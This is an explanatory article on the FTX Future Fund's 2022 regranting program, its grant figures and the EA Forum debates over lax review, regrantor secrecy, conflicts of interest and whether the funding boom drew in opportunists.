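# Criticisms of the FTX Future Fund Regranting Program and the 2022 Funding Boom

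## What was the regranting program, and how large was the 2022 funding boom?

The FTX Future Fund regranting program was an experiment in philanthropy that began in February 2022. The Future Fund was a new charitable fund with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets and largely deferred to them on who should get the money. Regrantors worked part-time and were not employees of the Fund. The program was part of a sudden expansion in the money available for effective altruism and AI safety. The program and the Fund both ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

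Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Some members practise earning to give, taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. Kahn reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022) that Bankman-Fried frequently told journalists he had only gone into finance because of this idea. Most Future Fund grants were based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. These grants funded AI safety (work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes), protection against pandemics, and the EA movement itself.

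When it launched, the FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle manage $1 billion. It had a team of four. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had worked at Open Philanthropy, the large EA-aligned funder now called Coefficient Giving. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. The Fund had no dedicated program officer for any of its areas of interest. In May, Beckstead told the Associated Press that about five people worked at the FTX Foundation, the Fund's parent body, and said, "It's a bit shoestring" (quoted in Beaty and Gamboa, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles*, 2022).

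### The scale of the boom

The effective altruism (EA) movement had little money in 2013. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its main organisations, worked out of a badly lit basement room in an estate agent's office and offered starting salaries of £15,000. It could pay its staff only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his entire savings. MacAskill (2022) told this story in May 2022, in *EA and the current funding situation*, to show how much the movement's funding had grown. By then Bankman-Fried had an estimated net worth of $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it. Two years earlier, the largest fortune behind EA causes had been the roughly $14 billion that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna had available for Coefficient Giving.

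MacAskill supposed that the Future Fund might make $300 million of grants in 2022, about 30% of what all EA funders would give that year. But at a 5% annual return, the Fund would have had to give away about $1.5 billion a year just to keep the wealth of Bankman-Fried and his colleague Gary Wang from growing. On this reasoning, good projects and people able to find them were scarcer than money. A funder with a handful of staff needed ways to give away a great deal of money without using much staff time, and regranting was one candidate.

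The reasoning depended on the fortune being real. MacAskill warned that crypto assets were volatile and hard to value, and that the total could drop sharply "if FTX crashes". He was on the fund's team, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

Another estimate, from August 2022, was close to his. It put total EA funding for the year at $741 million, with $262 million (35%) from the Future Fund, according to a comment on *FTX FAQ*. Both estimates are full-year forecasts, and the Fund shut down before the year ended, so they show what people expected in mid-2022 better than what anyone received. It is also unclear whether 2022 was a peak. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first showed a steady decline in grants from that year on, but its author withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied figures for more funders.

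The Fund became a major donor to AI safety within months. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the Fund's grants to the field at about $20 million by June 2022 and an estimated $32 million by August, though some of that money may never have arrived. For comparison, Coefficient Giving, probably the world's largest funder of AI safety, spent about $46 million on it in all of 2023.

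### How a regrant worked

The FTX Future Fund started with a pilot group of about 20 regrantors in late February and expanded to more than 100 in early April. Some came from the staff's existing networks, and people could also nominate themselves or others through a public form. In its call for regrantors, the Fund asked for people with good ideas that its staff would probably miss, and it favored those who did not already have easy access to money. The Fund did not publish the regrantors' names.

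Each regrantor received a budget of between about $100,000 and a few million dollars, with most towards the lower end. The Fund held the money, and any budget left unused after about six months expired. In total, the Fund set aside more than $100 million for the trial.

In one case, a regrantor came across a promising paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and wrote to propose funding Leach to work full-time on biosecurity policy. Under the program's rules, the regrantor was solely responsible for finding the idea, dealing with the grantee and vouching for the project's quality. The regrantor then recommended the grant to the Fund, which approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a pending offer from a law firm. The Fund also handled the payment. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022)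 lists the grant as $175,000 for research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

Fund staff checked each recommended grant before paying it, which usually took no more than 72 hours. They presumed that the project was among the best uses of the Fund's money, instead of assessing this as an ordinary funder would, and looked for reasons to refuse. They screened mainly for possible harms, effects on the surrounding community, and personal, professional or financial conflicts of interest. They also checked that the grant fitted the foundation's charitable purpose and tax status. They were less willing to fund organisations that EA funders already supported routinely, because the program was meant to fund new things.

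The screen for downsides mattered because many regrantors could each act alone. If 99 of them refused a harmful project, the hundredth could still back it by being more optimistic than the rest, a problem that writers in EA call the unilateralist's curse. Only the Fund's staff were in a position to stop such a grant, and critics later doubted that three days was long enough for their review.

The Fund paid regrantors for their work based on the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the payment depended on whether the Fund later gave money to projects they had seeded, which rewarded regrantors for finding projects early that the staff would later like. Regrantors who had spent their whole budget well could also get a new one.

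The program also had more than 50 grant recommenders, who had no budget but could suggest grants through a short form. The Fund gave their suggestions some deference but did not approve them by default. It chose who took part in which version of the program partly at random, because staff wanted to try several versions and hoped that some randomness would limit bad feeling about who had been chosen. Parker Whitfill suggested in a comment on the June update that the Fund could also use the randomness to learn which kinds of grantmaker made better grants, much as economists learn from the random assignment of judges to court cases. Someone would have to assess the results a few years later.

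### What the money had bought by June 2022

The Fund also gave money away through an open call and staff-led grants. Anyone could apply to the open call, which ran for three weeks in February and March 2022. The Fund received more than 1,700 applications and funded about 4% of them. For staff-led grants, the Fund's own team found and decided on the grants itself. By mid-June, the Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million through regranting, the open call and staff-led grants. The table gives the breakdown from Beckstead and colleagues, with averages calculated from their totals.

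| Route | Grants | Total | Average | Under $50,000 | $500,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M | about $185,000 | 110 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | about $27M | about $390,000 | 6 | 14 |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73M | about $2.9M | 3 | 16 |

Regrantors therefore made nearly two-thirds of the grants with less than a quarter of the money. The staff awarded more than half of the money through 25 decisions, including $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, itself a grantmaker, and about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

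The average regrant is misleading because the sizes were so uneven. The 110 regrants under $50,000 made up 65% of the number but only about 6% of the money, some $2 million. The 11 regrants of $500,000 or more accounted for about three-quarters of it. The largest, $5 million to Ought for building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model, was more than twice the value of all 110 small ones. The argument over regranting is therefore partly two arguments, one about a few large grants and one about many small grants to individuals. Regrantors made nearly all of the Fund's small grants, 110 of the 119 under $50,000.

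Artificial intelligence was the regrantors' largest subject, with 60 regrants worth about $11 million, roughly a third of both the number and the money. Four out of five of the Fund's AI grants came through regrantors. Besides the Ought grant, these included up to $490,000 for the ML Safety Scholars Program, in which up to 100 students would spend nine weeks of the summer on machine learning and AI safety. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer study and research, mostly in the same field. The next largest subject was effective altruism itself, with 41 regrants worth $7 million. A more unusual regrant put $150,000 towards Moncef Slaoui's memoir about directing Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

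By mid-June, over half the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and received another. Most regrantors had held their budgets for only about ten weeks, which explains some of the inactivity. The program was meant to draw on the judgement of more than 100 people, but at this point it was drawing on far fewer and had used less than a third of the money set aside.

The staff were still pleased with regranting and called it the model they were "most excited about" of those they had tried. They thought they would not otherwise have known about a majority of the opportunities it funded, though at that stage this was an impression, not a measurement. They also estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. On that estimate, deference changed the outcome for about a fifth of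 the money. Each dollar of regranting took less than half as much of the team's time as a dollar granted through the open call, not counting the hours regrantors put in. The staff were also disappointed that the open call attracted few new founders from outside EA. Locke_USA, a commenter on the update, thought the three-week window was too short to test for that, since people outside EA, many with full-time jobs, would need longer to develop a proposal.

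### Totals after June

Kahn reported that the Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The crypto news site ChainCatcher, citing the Fund's own information, reported in *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) that this covered only what the staff had committed, and that regrantors had promised over $50 million more. This is a weak source for an important number, but the split is plausible, since the staff-led grants and the open call had already reached about $100 million by June. If it is right, regrantors committed some $20 million between mid-June and September, and with a month of the trial left, they had used about half of the money set aside for them.

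The Fund paid some grants in instalments, so its commitments were larger than its payments. In October 2022 the FTX Foundation said it had given $140 million to date, $90 million of it through the Future Fund, according to a New York Times story that the Khaleej Times republished. The reporters could not establish how much of this had reached the recipients. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cited an unnamed person familiar with the Fund, who said that about $90 million of its promised grants would never be paid. Subtracting that from ChainCatcher's total leaves about $120 million. The Future Fund therefore probably delivered about $100 million, close to the minimum it had set itself in February and about a tenth of what it had thought possible.

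## Were the grants checked too lightly, and did they favour people with connections?

Complaints about the Future Fund's speed began before it published a list of its grants. Beckstead (2022) answered them in May in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*. He agreed that people had good reason to worry about money going out too fast with too little oversight, because the Fund's choices shaped what many people did with most of their working hours. But he rejected the impression that its procedure was roughly "YOLO #sendit".

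### Speed and checking

Beckstead listed five steps that came before a typical grant went out:

1. A staff member or regrantor recommended it.
2. A staff member screened it for red flags. Where necessary, others then reviewed legal risks, public relations, interference with other EA funders and possible harm to the community, in Slack channels set up for the purpose.
3. Technical experts reviewed it, if the subject called for them.
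4. Another staff member endorsed it.
5. Someone reviewed it independently and gave the final sign-off.

The Fund also consulted more than a dozen outside advisers, and Beckstead thanked staff at Coefficient Giving in particular. Two people read every application to the open call, and two or more further experts in the field read most of the successful ones. This is much more checking than the critics had pictured, and it helps explain how such a small team got through 1,700 applications.

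The Fund gave regrants a lighter review. Beckstead wrote that this process was mainly about avoiding downsides, with optional suggestions for improving the grant. The critics were largely right about regrants, since the Fund left regrantors to judge the quality of the grants.

The staff had taken precautions earlier. They designed the core of the program in early January and spent much of the time until the full launch in April consulting people with a stake in it and adjusting the rules. They wrote detailed guidance for regrantors, ran the pilot as a beta test and changed how the program paid people. After the launch, they began to treat grants for building the EA community as more sensitive in response to feedback.

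Linch (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, argued that most grantmakers should not spend long on any one application. Linch worked part-time for the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund separate from the FTX Future Fund. In Linch's view, clearly good and clearly bad applications need little time. Most of the rest are borderline because they would not achieve much either way, so a mistake about them matters little. A few are borderline because they might do either great good or great harm, and these deserve a long look if it can settle the question. Time spent on middling applications also leaves less time to find excellent ones.

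Linch offered the central claim, that more time would rarely change a decision, as a best guess. If it is right, the Future Fund's decision to screen regrants for harm and skip most other checks was sensible, as long as its staff could recognise the few dangerous grants. A commenter called Yitz suggested a simple test: write down a first verdict on a set of applications, spend a fixed amount of extra time on each, and count how often the verdict changes. Nobody replied with a result. Another commenter, Raphaël S, asked why grantmakers were part-time if their time was so valuable. The question applies to the Future Fund too. It had money for more staff, but Beckstead chose to hire slowly because early hires shape an organisation for years.

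The Braden Leach grant is the Fund's best example of a fast decision making a difference. A funder that took a month would probably have lost him to the law firm. The regrantor had already read Leach's paper and found it promising, so most of the judgement about quality came before the 24 hours began. The staff only had to check for harm, and paying a law graduate to do research carries little risk. The case gives less support for deciding nearly every regrant within 72 hours, whether or not the recipient faced a deadline, though Beckstead said complex decisions could take as long as needed.

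All of these checks came before payment. One recipient's recollection, written more than two years after the collapse, gives some idea of what happened later. Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, received two grants worth $33,000 in the summer of 2022 for a project to find or train research analysts. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* she described regrantors as working with "some but not much oversight from FTX". When her project ended with money left over, her regrantor let her redirect it to anything reasonable. She also recalled FTX telling her that she didn't have to pay tax on the grants. She now considers this her clearest sign that something was wrong at the foundation, but says she dismissed it at the time as ordinary EA messiness.

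### The 80% estimate

The Fund published one figure that bears on the quality of the regrants. Beckstead and colleagues estimated that they would probably have made about 80% of them, by value, anyway. If so, roughly $6 million of the $31 million was granted only because the Fund deferred to its regrantors.

The estimate is only partly reassuring, because it measures agreement between regrantors and staff rather than what the projects achieved. The staff who made it had already approved every grant, and the Fund's way of paying regrantors gave regrantors a reason to pick projects the staff would like. The staff were cautious about the figure and judged wasteful spending "better than expected, but too early to tell".

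The staff also counted by value, so the 80% figure mostly reflects a handful of large grants, such as the one to Ought. The regrants under $50,000 totalled so little that the staff could have disagreed with every one of them and still reported 80%. The figure therefore gives almost no information about the many small grants to individuals, where a regrantor was perhaps most likely to be backing someone they knew.

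The staff gave no numbers on harmful grants. They wrote that their screening had weeded out some proposals that looked harmful or inappropriate, though not many, and that they might have lost some worthwhile projects through caution.

Parker Whitfill, the commenter who wanted to learn from the partly random choice of regrantors, proposed two other ways to measure results. The first, known as a regression discontinuity design, was for staff to score borderline projects, fund those above a certain mark, and later compare projects just above the mark with those just below it. The two groups would be almost alike apart from the money, so any difference in what they achieved would probably be due to the grants. The second was to approve or refuse some grants at random. Both methods would require the Fund to assess rejected projects as well as funded ones.

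A cut-off would have been hard to find among the regrants, because staff approved them by default instead of ranking them. The open call was better suited to the method, because its first reviewers scored applications out of ten. But that score did not decide the outcome, since the Fund rejected 82% of the applications that scored six or more. The Fund would have needed a score or vote at the final stage to make a clean comparison.

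Later assessors would also have had few predictions to compare with results. Beckstead said the Fund tended to make rough cost-effectiveness calculations when staff disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund a whole area, which covered a minority of decisions. By June the staff were working on a standard method for estimating cost-effectiveness, and they planned to review the quality of the regrants more systematically after the trial ended in the autumn. Kahn reported that the Fund's leaders resigned together in November.

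### Secrecy and the way in

Beckstead's post in May invited people to report grants that had been significant mistakes. One commenter pointed out that outsiders could hardly criticise the Fund's grantmaking when much of it was undisclosed. Beckstead conceded that the Fund had been "under-communicating". Around the end of June, four months after its launch, the Fund put searchable lists of its public grants and regrants online. That dealt with much of the complaint, though the regrantors' names stayed private.

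A reader called quinn responded to the June update by asking for a list of regrantors by subject, with email addresses. The replies are the fullest defence of anonymity from the time. Jeff Kaufman expected that people seeking money would overwhelm anyone on such a list. He added that regranting was meant to let people use local knowledge they already had, not to deputise them to receive applications. Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the system easy to game. Someone with a harmful project could approach regrantors one by one until one said yes, a form of the unilateralist's curse.

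Gavin, another commenter, imagined a stranger reading a regrantor's whole blog to design a project the regrantor could not resist. He also worried that, in a community where friends and colleagues are often the same people, a known regrantor might start to wonder whether every new acquaintance was after money. A former grantmaker had told him that flattery was part of why they left the job. Linch shared the fear but was unsure that money was worse in this respect than the other things people in EA want from each other, such as jobs, advice and prestige.

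Gavin also listed the drawbacks of secrecy: nepotism, too little accountability, and an incentive for people to socialise in the San Francisco Bay Area. He judged these smaller than the drawbacks of publicity.

Without the regrantor's name, nobody outside the Fund could check whether a regrantor and a recipient were friends, colleagues or housemates. Publishing the names after the six-month trial would have allowed such checks, while still protecting regrantors from most of the flattery while the trial ran. Manifund, a later regranting platform, publishes the regrantor's name and reasons with each grant.

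Gavin's view also depended on the open call, which he thought had balanced the private regrantors by giving outsiders another way in. He asked what would replace it. The call had been brief, and even people close to EA and crypto missed it. Minh Nguyen, who had links to both and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, heard about the Fund only in mid-April, through a chance retweet. By the end of June the Fund had no plans for another call in the next few months. It had also closed the public forms for recommending grants and expressing interest, because they had produced less useful information than it hoped. For the rest of the trial, a person who knew neither a regrantor nor the staff had no obvious way to ask for money. Gavin suggested that regrantors could post anonymous descriptions of what they wanted to fund, with an application form attached, so that strangers could apply while the regrantors'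 names stayed private.

### No reasons for the rejected

The Fund rejected more than 1,600 open-call applications and gave almost none of those applicants a reason. In a comment on Beckstead's clarification, Tee, who worked with project leaders in EA, reported that many of them were struggling to understand the decisions. Some established organisations had received nothing, or much less than they asked for, and then had to explain to their own backers what this implied about their work.

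Beckstead replied that giving everyone detailed feedback would have taken a great deal of time and significantly cut the Fund's total output for the year. He added that any one rejected applicant was unlikely to respond to a clumsy sentence with a lawsuit threat or an angry Twitter thread, but that among thousands of applicants at least one probably would. Another defender, Rob, said he would probably prefer a 20% chance of a grant without feedback to a 10% chance with it.

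Several critics asked for something much smaller. Khorton, who regularly gave feedback to more than 80 people, proposed a few categories written in advance, and Rob accepted that choosing a main reason from a list would probably be fine. A former interviewer at Triplebyte, a company that assessed programmers, said interviewers there marked boxes for particular weaknesses, and the company's email to the candidate included a prepared paragraph of advice for each ticked box. The interviewer said that every candidate got feedback, that it took about 30 extra seconds per person, and that fears of lawsuits and public rows proved much overblown.

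At that rate, 1,600 replies would have taken a little over 13 hours, plus the time to write the paragraphs. Grant applications are harder to sort into standard categories than programming interviews. Linch wrote that most projects within a fund's scope are rejected because of doubts about the applicant or their fit with the project, and this is awkward to put in a form letter. But the Fund's own account of the open call suggests that standard categories would have covered many cases. A large majority of applications were not very focused on its goals, and one of the staff's most common complaints was that proposals were too vague. The Fund could have told applicants either of these things without insulting them. Its defence justifies not giving detailed feedback, but it doesn't justify leaving out tick-box feedback. Beckstead called the Triplebyte model interesting and said the Fund might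 try something like it for people who had very nearly got a grant.

### Conflicts of interest among regrantors

The program depended on personal connections. In its call for regrantors, the Fund encouraged them to look for easy opportunities to support people in their own networks. It paid them partly by the volume of their grants, which gave them a reason to spend, though it also paid for quality. The staff who screened the grants for conflicts of interest belonged to the same small community, as did many of the people they asked for advice.

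Linch argued that a grantmaker in EA who wants to do the most good cannot avoid conflicts. Fields such as AI safety and forecasting are so small that the person who knows enough to judge a project often knows the applicant too. If the best-informed people always step aside, the decisions get worse and their colleagues have to spend time catching up. Linch had started by stepping aside over even minor ties and later settled on a scale:

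| Tie to the applicant | Linch's practice |
|---|---|
| Romantic relationship | Always step aside |
| Shared employer or home | Very likely step aside |
| Close friendship | Probably step aside |
| Other relationships | Disclose, and normally still take part |

Linch also made an effort not to become too friendly with grantees.

A commenter called ofer, who wanted stricter rules, quoted the internal policy of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund. Under that policy, a grantmaker with a close tie to an applicant should by default take no part in the discussion or the vote, but if nobody else could evaluate the application well, a conflicted evaluation was considered better than none. ofer disagreed with that exception for projects meant to reduce the risk of human extinction, because it is often very hard to tell whether such a project will help or do harm, and friendship can easily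 sway the judgement. ofer thought it better not to fund a project that would get money only through the vote of the applicant's close friend. ofer also wanted a detailed policy for these cases, probably a public one, so that grantmakers would not have to decide for themselves.

Regranting makes conflicts of interest harder to handle. If a committee member has a conflict, the other members can decide without them. A regrantor decides alone, so stepping aside means dropping the grant or finding someone else to make it. Screening by the Fund's staff was therefore the main protection, and it relied on staff knowing about the tie. The June update gives no count of regrants that staff refused because of a conflict.

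Connections clearly helped people get regrants, since regrantors were supposed to use their networks. The published lists don't name the regrantors, so they can't show whether regrantors passed over better projects to fund their friends.

### Conflicts in the staff-led grants

The documented connections between the Fund's leaders and its grantees involve grants that the Fund's own team made, not regrants. Kahn reported that the Fund had given substantial sums to groups with close ties to its leaders, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, whose website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Grants to these two organisations made up about two-fifths of the staff-led money.

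Beckstead and MacAskill were also on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. An EA Forum user questioned this in *Isn't this a conflict of interest and self-dealing*, charging that the two helped to run a fund that then gave millions to organisations they also helped to govern. Donors often sit on the boards of charities they support, so the overlap does not by itself prove misconduct, which depends on how the people involved handled it.

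The best evidence comes from the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). The Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, investigated the British arm of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed. It found that the two trustees' roles had made it unclear when they were acting for the charity and when for the FTX Foundation. The charity's governing document included rules on conflicts of interest, but the charity gave trustees and staff no formal training or guidance on them. Until October 2022 it did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts. The Commission concluded that this had exposed the charity to risk, but found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the money from the FTX Foundation, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests.

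After the collapse, the other trustees excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about the FTX bankruptcy. *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* says that Beckstead was recused from November 2022 and stepped down in August 2023 because the recusal left him too little to contribute. MacAskill also resigned during the inquiry. A commenter on *Should EVF consider appointing new board members* said that a recusal starting in November implies there was none when the grants were made, but acknowledged not knowing the facts and said the two might have recused themselves earlier as well.

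The Commission cleared the trustees of acting against the charity, but receiving $14 million seldom harms a charity. The more serious worry is whether a team at the donor without these ties would have given the same organisations as much. Answering that requires knowing who at the Future Fund proposed and approved the grants, and neither the Commission's report nor the June update includes this.

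## Did easy money change who joined and what they believed?

In the spring of 2022, writers on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, argued about how the money was affecting people beyond grant recipients, including students who had only just heard of EA. Some feared that free trips and paid roles would make sincere people less critical, and others that the money would attract people who only pretended to care.

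Much of the spending critics complained about went to community building, meaning the student groups, retreats and conferences that bring people into EA. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead said the Future Fund was not the main funder of most of this work, though he accepted that some of the Fund's grantees might be spending too much. Coefficient Giving's team for longtermist community building had given $60 million in 2021, before the Fund existed. These criticisms therefore apply more to the funding boom as a whole than to regranting.

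### Free trips and honest doubt

In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, Rosenfeld (2022) thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile but worried about its side effects. A few years earlier, people at EA meet-ups had felt uncomfortable eating in expensive restaurants when the money could have gone to charity. By 2022, EA groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners to get people talking.

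Rosenfeld now heard objections to the spending more often than to EA's ideas. People asked whether transatlantic flights to a conference, or a weekend in an Airbnb for privileged students, could be the best use of charitable money. Some of these critics were committed members of EA groups, and one was a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. The spending could therefore drive away the people most likely to take the movement's principles seriously.

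Rosenfeld also argued that the money could bias what people believed. A first-year student might read a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's book on EA, and become curious. If the student starts a longtermist group, EA organisations will pay them for the work, cover the group's costs and fly them to conferences around the world. No other student society offers as much. The student then has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism and a good reason to stay despite doubts. Rosenfeld thought longtermism was especially vulnerable to this bias because it was the best-funded part of EA and the one where it was hardest to tell whether a project was working.

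The evidence was anecdotal. Rosenfeld had spoken to several organisers who were not convinced of longtermism but followed the money, and had heard people talk, possibly as a joke, about pretending to be an EA to get a free trip. One reader asked for a proper survey, because a few casual remarks could easily look like a consensus.

After its spring retreat, Harvard's EA group asked participants to rate how uncomfortable the spending had made them on a scale from 1 to 10. The 18 people who returned the survey gave a mean answer of 3.1, with a median of 3 and a most common answer of 1. Nobody mentioned money in the open questions, and several people suggested improvements that would have cost more. One person answered 9 but also gave the retreat 9 out of 10 for making them want to be part of EA, and the organiser thought they had probably read the discomfort scale backwards.

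The organiser acknowledged that the sample consisted of people who had accepted a free retreat. The survey therefore probably missed anyone put off by the idea. It doesn't test Rosenfeld's second argument, because students whose doubts had faded after a free trip would also report feeling comfortable and keen to join.

### People who only pretend to care

In April 2022, CitizenTen, a newcomer to the forum, made a blunter complaint in *The Vultures Are Circling*, which *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes at length. CitizenTen described people boasting online that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause, and chat groups devoted to gaming the application process. One temptation was the Atlas Fellowship, which offered young people a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions attached.

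When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen said the evidence was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations, and apologised if the post had been too alarmist. The post had already said that sincere people far outnumbered the rest. CitizenTen also argued against stricter funding, because it would make EA as timid as other institutions, and against loyalty tests, because they would punish independent thinking.

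In May, Ben Kuhn explained why even a few opportunists might matter. His argument runs as follows:

1. Large sums attract people who want money or power and do not share the movement's aims.
2. These people put all their effort into getting ahead, while sincere people put theirs into the work, so the opportunists tend to gain more money and influence.
3. Opportunists prefer to work with others like themselves, who are less likely to expose them.
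4. They control what the people above them hear. A sincere leader with the power to remove them may never find out that there is a problem.
5. Sincere people dislike working in such places and leave, which raises the opportunists' share again.

Kuhn thought opportunists' share of the money would keep rising towards 100% unless someone took countermeasures. If they took only half, EA would be about half as effective, which might be tolerable. He based this prediction on large companies. He had heard that at one, senior staff from other departments signed a memo opposing an incompetent manager's promotion, and the company refused the promotion once but approved it in the next round.

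Kuhn's evidence from EA was much thinner. He had heard second-hand that people were saying you could get free things by saying a few of the right words. He had also met someone with substantial funding who admitted that their project hardly fitted the donors' stated goals, though he thought the project could still do a lot of good. He believed that more funding was probably still great for the movement overall.

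Several replies challenged the second step. They argued that saying the right things might win someone a first grant, but the next would depend on results, so an opportunist would have to do good work or stop advancing. They also pointed out that funders had turned down many committed EAs. One reader accepted that grift might reach, say, 25% of spending, but expected colleagues and managers to catch blatant cases and thought a determined swindler could make more money elsewhere.

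The high rejection rate shows that applicants needed more than a few right words, but it doesn't show that reviewers could tell a sincere application from a clever imitation. Another commenter noted that a very high bar can even encourage faking. A company that hires only the top performers at interview may end up with the people who found the questions beforehand.

The argument that results would expose opportunists is better, but it works only if funders can see results. In longtermist work, results can take years to appear, which was Rosenfeld's point about weak feedback. When a reader asked which AI safety organisations had lost funding because of poor results, another reader named one and said the other examples were not public.

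The Future Fund lasted nine months, too short a time to test Kuhn's prediction fairly, because his mechanism needs years of promotions and repeat grants. He was right that abundant money creates an incentive to deceive, but he gave little evidence that opportunists were already taking over. The worst deception of 2022 came from the donor, Bankman-Fried. He later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

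Some people outside the movement had similar worries. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Trevor Klee argued in September 2022 that the Future Fund's rapid spending would attract opportunists to EA. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* reports that, after the collapse, Vox accused the movement of enabling Bankman-Fried.

### Frugality, pay and status

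Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in reply to Rosenfeld that EA had used frugality as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism. MacAskill made the same point in *EA and the current funding situation*. Someone who lives on rice and beans and gives money away is probably sincere, but an outsider can't easily tell whether someone who flies business class is doing it to save energy for important work.

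Frugality is not a perfect signal. In the same post, MacAskill praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Corolla. But Bankman-Fried also spent money on private jets and a luxury penthouse in the Bahamas, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

Todd also thought frugality had drawbacks. It led groups to turn down cheap, useful things, such as a bigger table at a student fair, and it made people feel guilty until they burned out. It kept out people from poor backgrounds, people with dependents, and people who wanted an ordinary middle-class family life, who went to work for big technology companies instead. He wanted other signals that are hard to fake, such as giving away 10% of one's income or taking on ambitious projects that may well fail.

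The frugality of EA groups put off Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, when he first got involved. They hesitated to pay for retreats, dinners and salaries even when the benefits seemed to outweigh the costs. This made him suspect that many members wanted to act the way altruistic people are supposed to act, without working out what would do the most good. Ryan Carey added that a frugal movement attracts frugal people, so its members will underestimate how many outsiders feel as Hubinger did.

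Pay caused a similar disagreement. The Centre for Effective Altruism started with salaries of £15,000. Ben West, who was hiring for an EA organisation in 2022, said more job candidates asked him why the pay wasn't far above market rates, given how important the work was, than asked why it was so high.

A commenter, Ben Jamin, was sad that community building had become a comfortable job with some status. Earlier student organisers had worked long hours unpaid, and he trusted the typical new organiser less, though he admitted this might have little to do with how much good they did. Manuel Allgaier, the director of EA Germany, disagreed. He said the work was still hard, paid less than he and his peers could earn elsewhere, and had less status than research.

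Neither of them gave salary figures. CitizenTen claimed to know 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary and 21-year-olds with six- or seven-figure grants. The Future Fund's published regrants to university students for summer study were much smaller, no more than $20,000 each. Nobody seems to have published data isolating the effect of FTX's money on EA pay or on the kind of person who joined. That effect would be hard to isolate because Coefficient Giving was expanding its spending at the same time.

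Distinguishing salaries from perks resolves some of the disagreement. Decent pay lets people without savings take a job in EA, as Todd wanted, but lavish perks can put them off. One commenter described a party where the hosts spent hundreds of pounds of EA money on food that guests were obviously never going to eat. At a similar event, another guest told Chris Shaw that such habits alienate young EAs from less privileged backgrounds.

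Linch replied that the party was trivial compared with the largest misallocations in EA, and that the guests' time was worth more than the food. If each of 30 guests' time is worth $100 an hour, a party uses $50 worth of their time every minute. Another commenter, Aleks_K, pointed out that most of the guests would otherwise have been relaxing somewhere else, not working. Trevor Levin had seen this reasoning go badly wrong. It makes sense not to spend half an hour of a meeting saving $10 on a food order, but people had concluded that it wasn't worth a few hours of one organiser's time to save thousands.

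### The case for spending more

MacAskill agreed with many of the complaints. He wanted people in EA to avoid needless luxury and flippant remarks about money, and he worried that people would come to believe whatever helped them get funded, though he thought excessive deference to people regarded as especially clever was probably a bigger threat to clear thinking. But he thought EA was more likely to fail by leaving good things undone than by doing harm. He called the right attitude "judicious ambition".

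Part of his reasoning was that people criticise bad projects but hardly ever criticise anyone for failing to start an organisation that should have existed. He also thought it was very hard to give away much more money and still spend it well. His example was the Gates Foundation, which gives away about $6 billion a year, more than any other foundation. He calculated that its assets, counting the wealth pledged to it, had more than tripled since 2000, and that it was giving away less than half of what they earned.

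The same difficulty led him to defend many small bets. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 and 99 achieve nothing. The last one reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's next-best option. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million. This is a good argument for small regrants, as long as someone checks later which grant succeeded. The Future Fund planned to review its regrants systematically, but only after the regranting trial.

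MacAskill's argument about recruitment has held up less well. He estimated that EA had raised over $30 billion in potential donations, mostly Bankman-Fried's fortune, for about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1. Even if EA could not repeat FTX's success, he suggested, the return would still be well above 10 to 1. He also calculated that a $200 place at a retreat would pay for itself if it had a one in 500,000 chance of producing a $100 million donor. He added that cheaper options were better if they worked as well, and that excessive spending could backfire. But his calculation counts only the benefits of recruiting a very rich donor, who can also do enormous damage, as Bankman-Fried did.

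### The argument returns with AI money

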